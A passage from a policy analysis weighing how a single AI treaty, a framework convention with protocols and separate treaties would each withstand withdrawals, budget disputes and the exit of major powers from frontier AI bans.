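The single treaty is the most fragile option, because a government that wanted to leave over a finding on facial recognition would have to abandon the training limits too. An ordinary framework has a similar weakness, but the sample convention's survival clause removes most of it.

Separate treaties are best protected from each other's disputes. They can still compete for money, staff and diplomats' time, and if one collapsed, no shared forum would remain. The sample convention has such a forum, but its protocols share a secretariat, so a large contributor could hurt both by withholding its dues over one. Each protocol should therefore be able to hire its own staff if the shared budget fails.

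No design can protect the frontier bans if the United States or China withdraws from them. The sample convention's parties would at least have somewhere to negotiate a replacement. A separate frontier treaty would need its own standing conference for that.
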